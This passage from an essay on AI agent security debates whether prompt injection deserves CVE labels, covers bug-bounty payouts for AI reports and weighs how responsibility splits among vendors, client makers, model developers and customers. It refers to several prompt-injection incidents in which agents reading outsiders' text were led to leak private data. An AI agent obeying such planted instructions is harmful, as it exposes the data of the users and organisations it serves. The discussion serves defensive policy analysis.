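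TeMPOraL and vidarh are probably right about the model, but that doesn't excuse the vendor. Even if an agent that reads strangers' text can be persuaded to misuse its access, the vendor can withhold the private table or the outgoing email tool from it.

David C calls prompt injection a class of application vulnerability, so his article doesn't support vendors who refuse to call it a vulnerability. But he disagrees that it can be fixed completely. He compares the present with the years before 2010, when websites adopted SQL faster than protections against SQL injection. A decade of breaches passed before safer defaults made those attacks rare. He adds that language models may be a poor fit for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

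### What the label changes

A CVE reaches people who don't read security blogs. In *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller warns that without a CVE, a company's staff may find the same attack described under three names or miss it altogether. Keller works for a company that sells vulnerability management, but the warning applies to Comment and Control.

A CVE is much less useful to a vulnerability scanner when it covers a hosted service. Microsoft's ShareLeak record lists no version number because customers can't install or remove a version of Copilot Studio. Administrators can still learn of the weakness from the record and check their logs for thefts that happened before the repair. Salesforce's customers needed the same notice after PipeLeak.

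A CVE record also doesn't show how urgent a problem is. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first. For an agent, details of the organisation's own setup are often more useful for judging urgency, such as whether strangers can write to anything the agent reads and which data its token gives it access to.

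The label affects researchers' pay more directly. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, reports of unauthorised data access were accepted in all nine mentions, reports of prompt injection in ten of fourteen, and reports of jailbreaks in three of eleven. Researchers therefore have good reason to lead a report with the data access and describe the prompt injection afterwards. Of 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI reports, 20 paid the same as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most others and four paid less, so agent attacks do not generally earn lower bounties.

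Vendors may also fix a flaw sooner if they accept it as a vulnerability, though the cases don't prove it. Microsoft patched ShareLeak about seven weeks after Capsule found it, but Atlassian took eight months to fix RovoBlast, which was a product flaw by any definition.

### Who gains from each description

Security companies benefit from calling something a critical vulnerability, because the phrase attracts attention. Those that sell guardrails also benefit from saying that the vendor can't patch it, because customers then need another product. Invariant did both in its disclosure. Aim Security's co-founder told Fortune (2025) that the team spent about three months studying Copilot to look for such weaknesses and then develop guardrails against them.

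The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped. Kiteworks, for one, exaggerates when it concludes from a survey that roughly nine in ten security leaders admit they couldn't stop an attack like GitLost. In that survey, 12% of organisations reported high confidence in their ability to prevent attacks through accounts used by software, but someone can lack high confidence without expecting to fail.

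Vendors have the opposite interest. Salesforce looks better if PipeLeak is seen as a configuration problem, and Atlassian looks better if connecting an agent is seen as the customer's decision. These interests are reasons to check each claim against what the software did. The expired domain was on Salesforce's list and GitHub's server had no bug in May 2025, regardless of Noma's and GitHub's interests.

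### Dividing the responsibility

The vendor should be responsible for the limits it says it enforces and for the defaults it ships. A switch labelled as turning off web access has to turn off every tool that reaches the web. The vendor also knows which of its tools show text to outsiders, so it is in the best position to offer narrow permissions and to ask for confirmation before the first public reply. Supabase accepted much of this in 2025. It said no security team would approve the setup General Analysis attacked, but conceded that people building software alone have no security team and that Supabase had to help them.

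The client maker controls parts of the system that the vendor can't see. Cursor, for example, has access to the whole conversation and decides whether "always allow" covers one call or every future call to a tool. If GitHub's server labels an issue as untrusted and the client doesn't act on the label, GitHub can't protect the user on its own. Cursor's reply to Simakov advised users to connect only to servers with trusted content, which left developers to judge what content to trust.

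Model developers can make agents less likely to follow instructions from strangers, and can publish how well their models resist attackers who refine their attempts. They should also warn customers when an update makes a model easier to hijack in some setting, because the change is unlikely to appear in the CVE list. Even a small risk of hijacking can be unacceptable if the agent has access to thousands of customers' records.

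The customer decides which services to connect and how much access to grant. To judge these choices, David C suggests assuming that an attacker could use the agent's tools directly and asking how bad the result would be. At the bicycle-hire company, Vic would have a database connection that can read every payment token, which the company would surely refuse to give him.

The company can act on the answer only if the vendor offers narrower permissions. In July 2025, the company could have limited the agent to a test database, and since October 2026 it can use a token without write access. It still can't get a Supabase token that covers the messages table but not the keys table. If the company needs an agent to read live tickets, Supabase is responsible for not offering that option.
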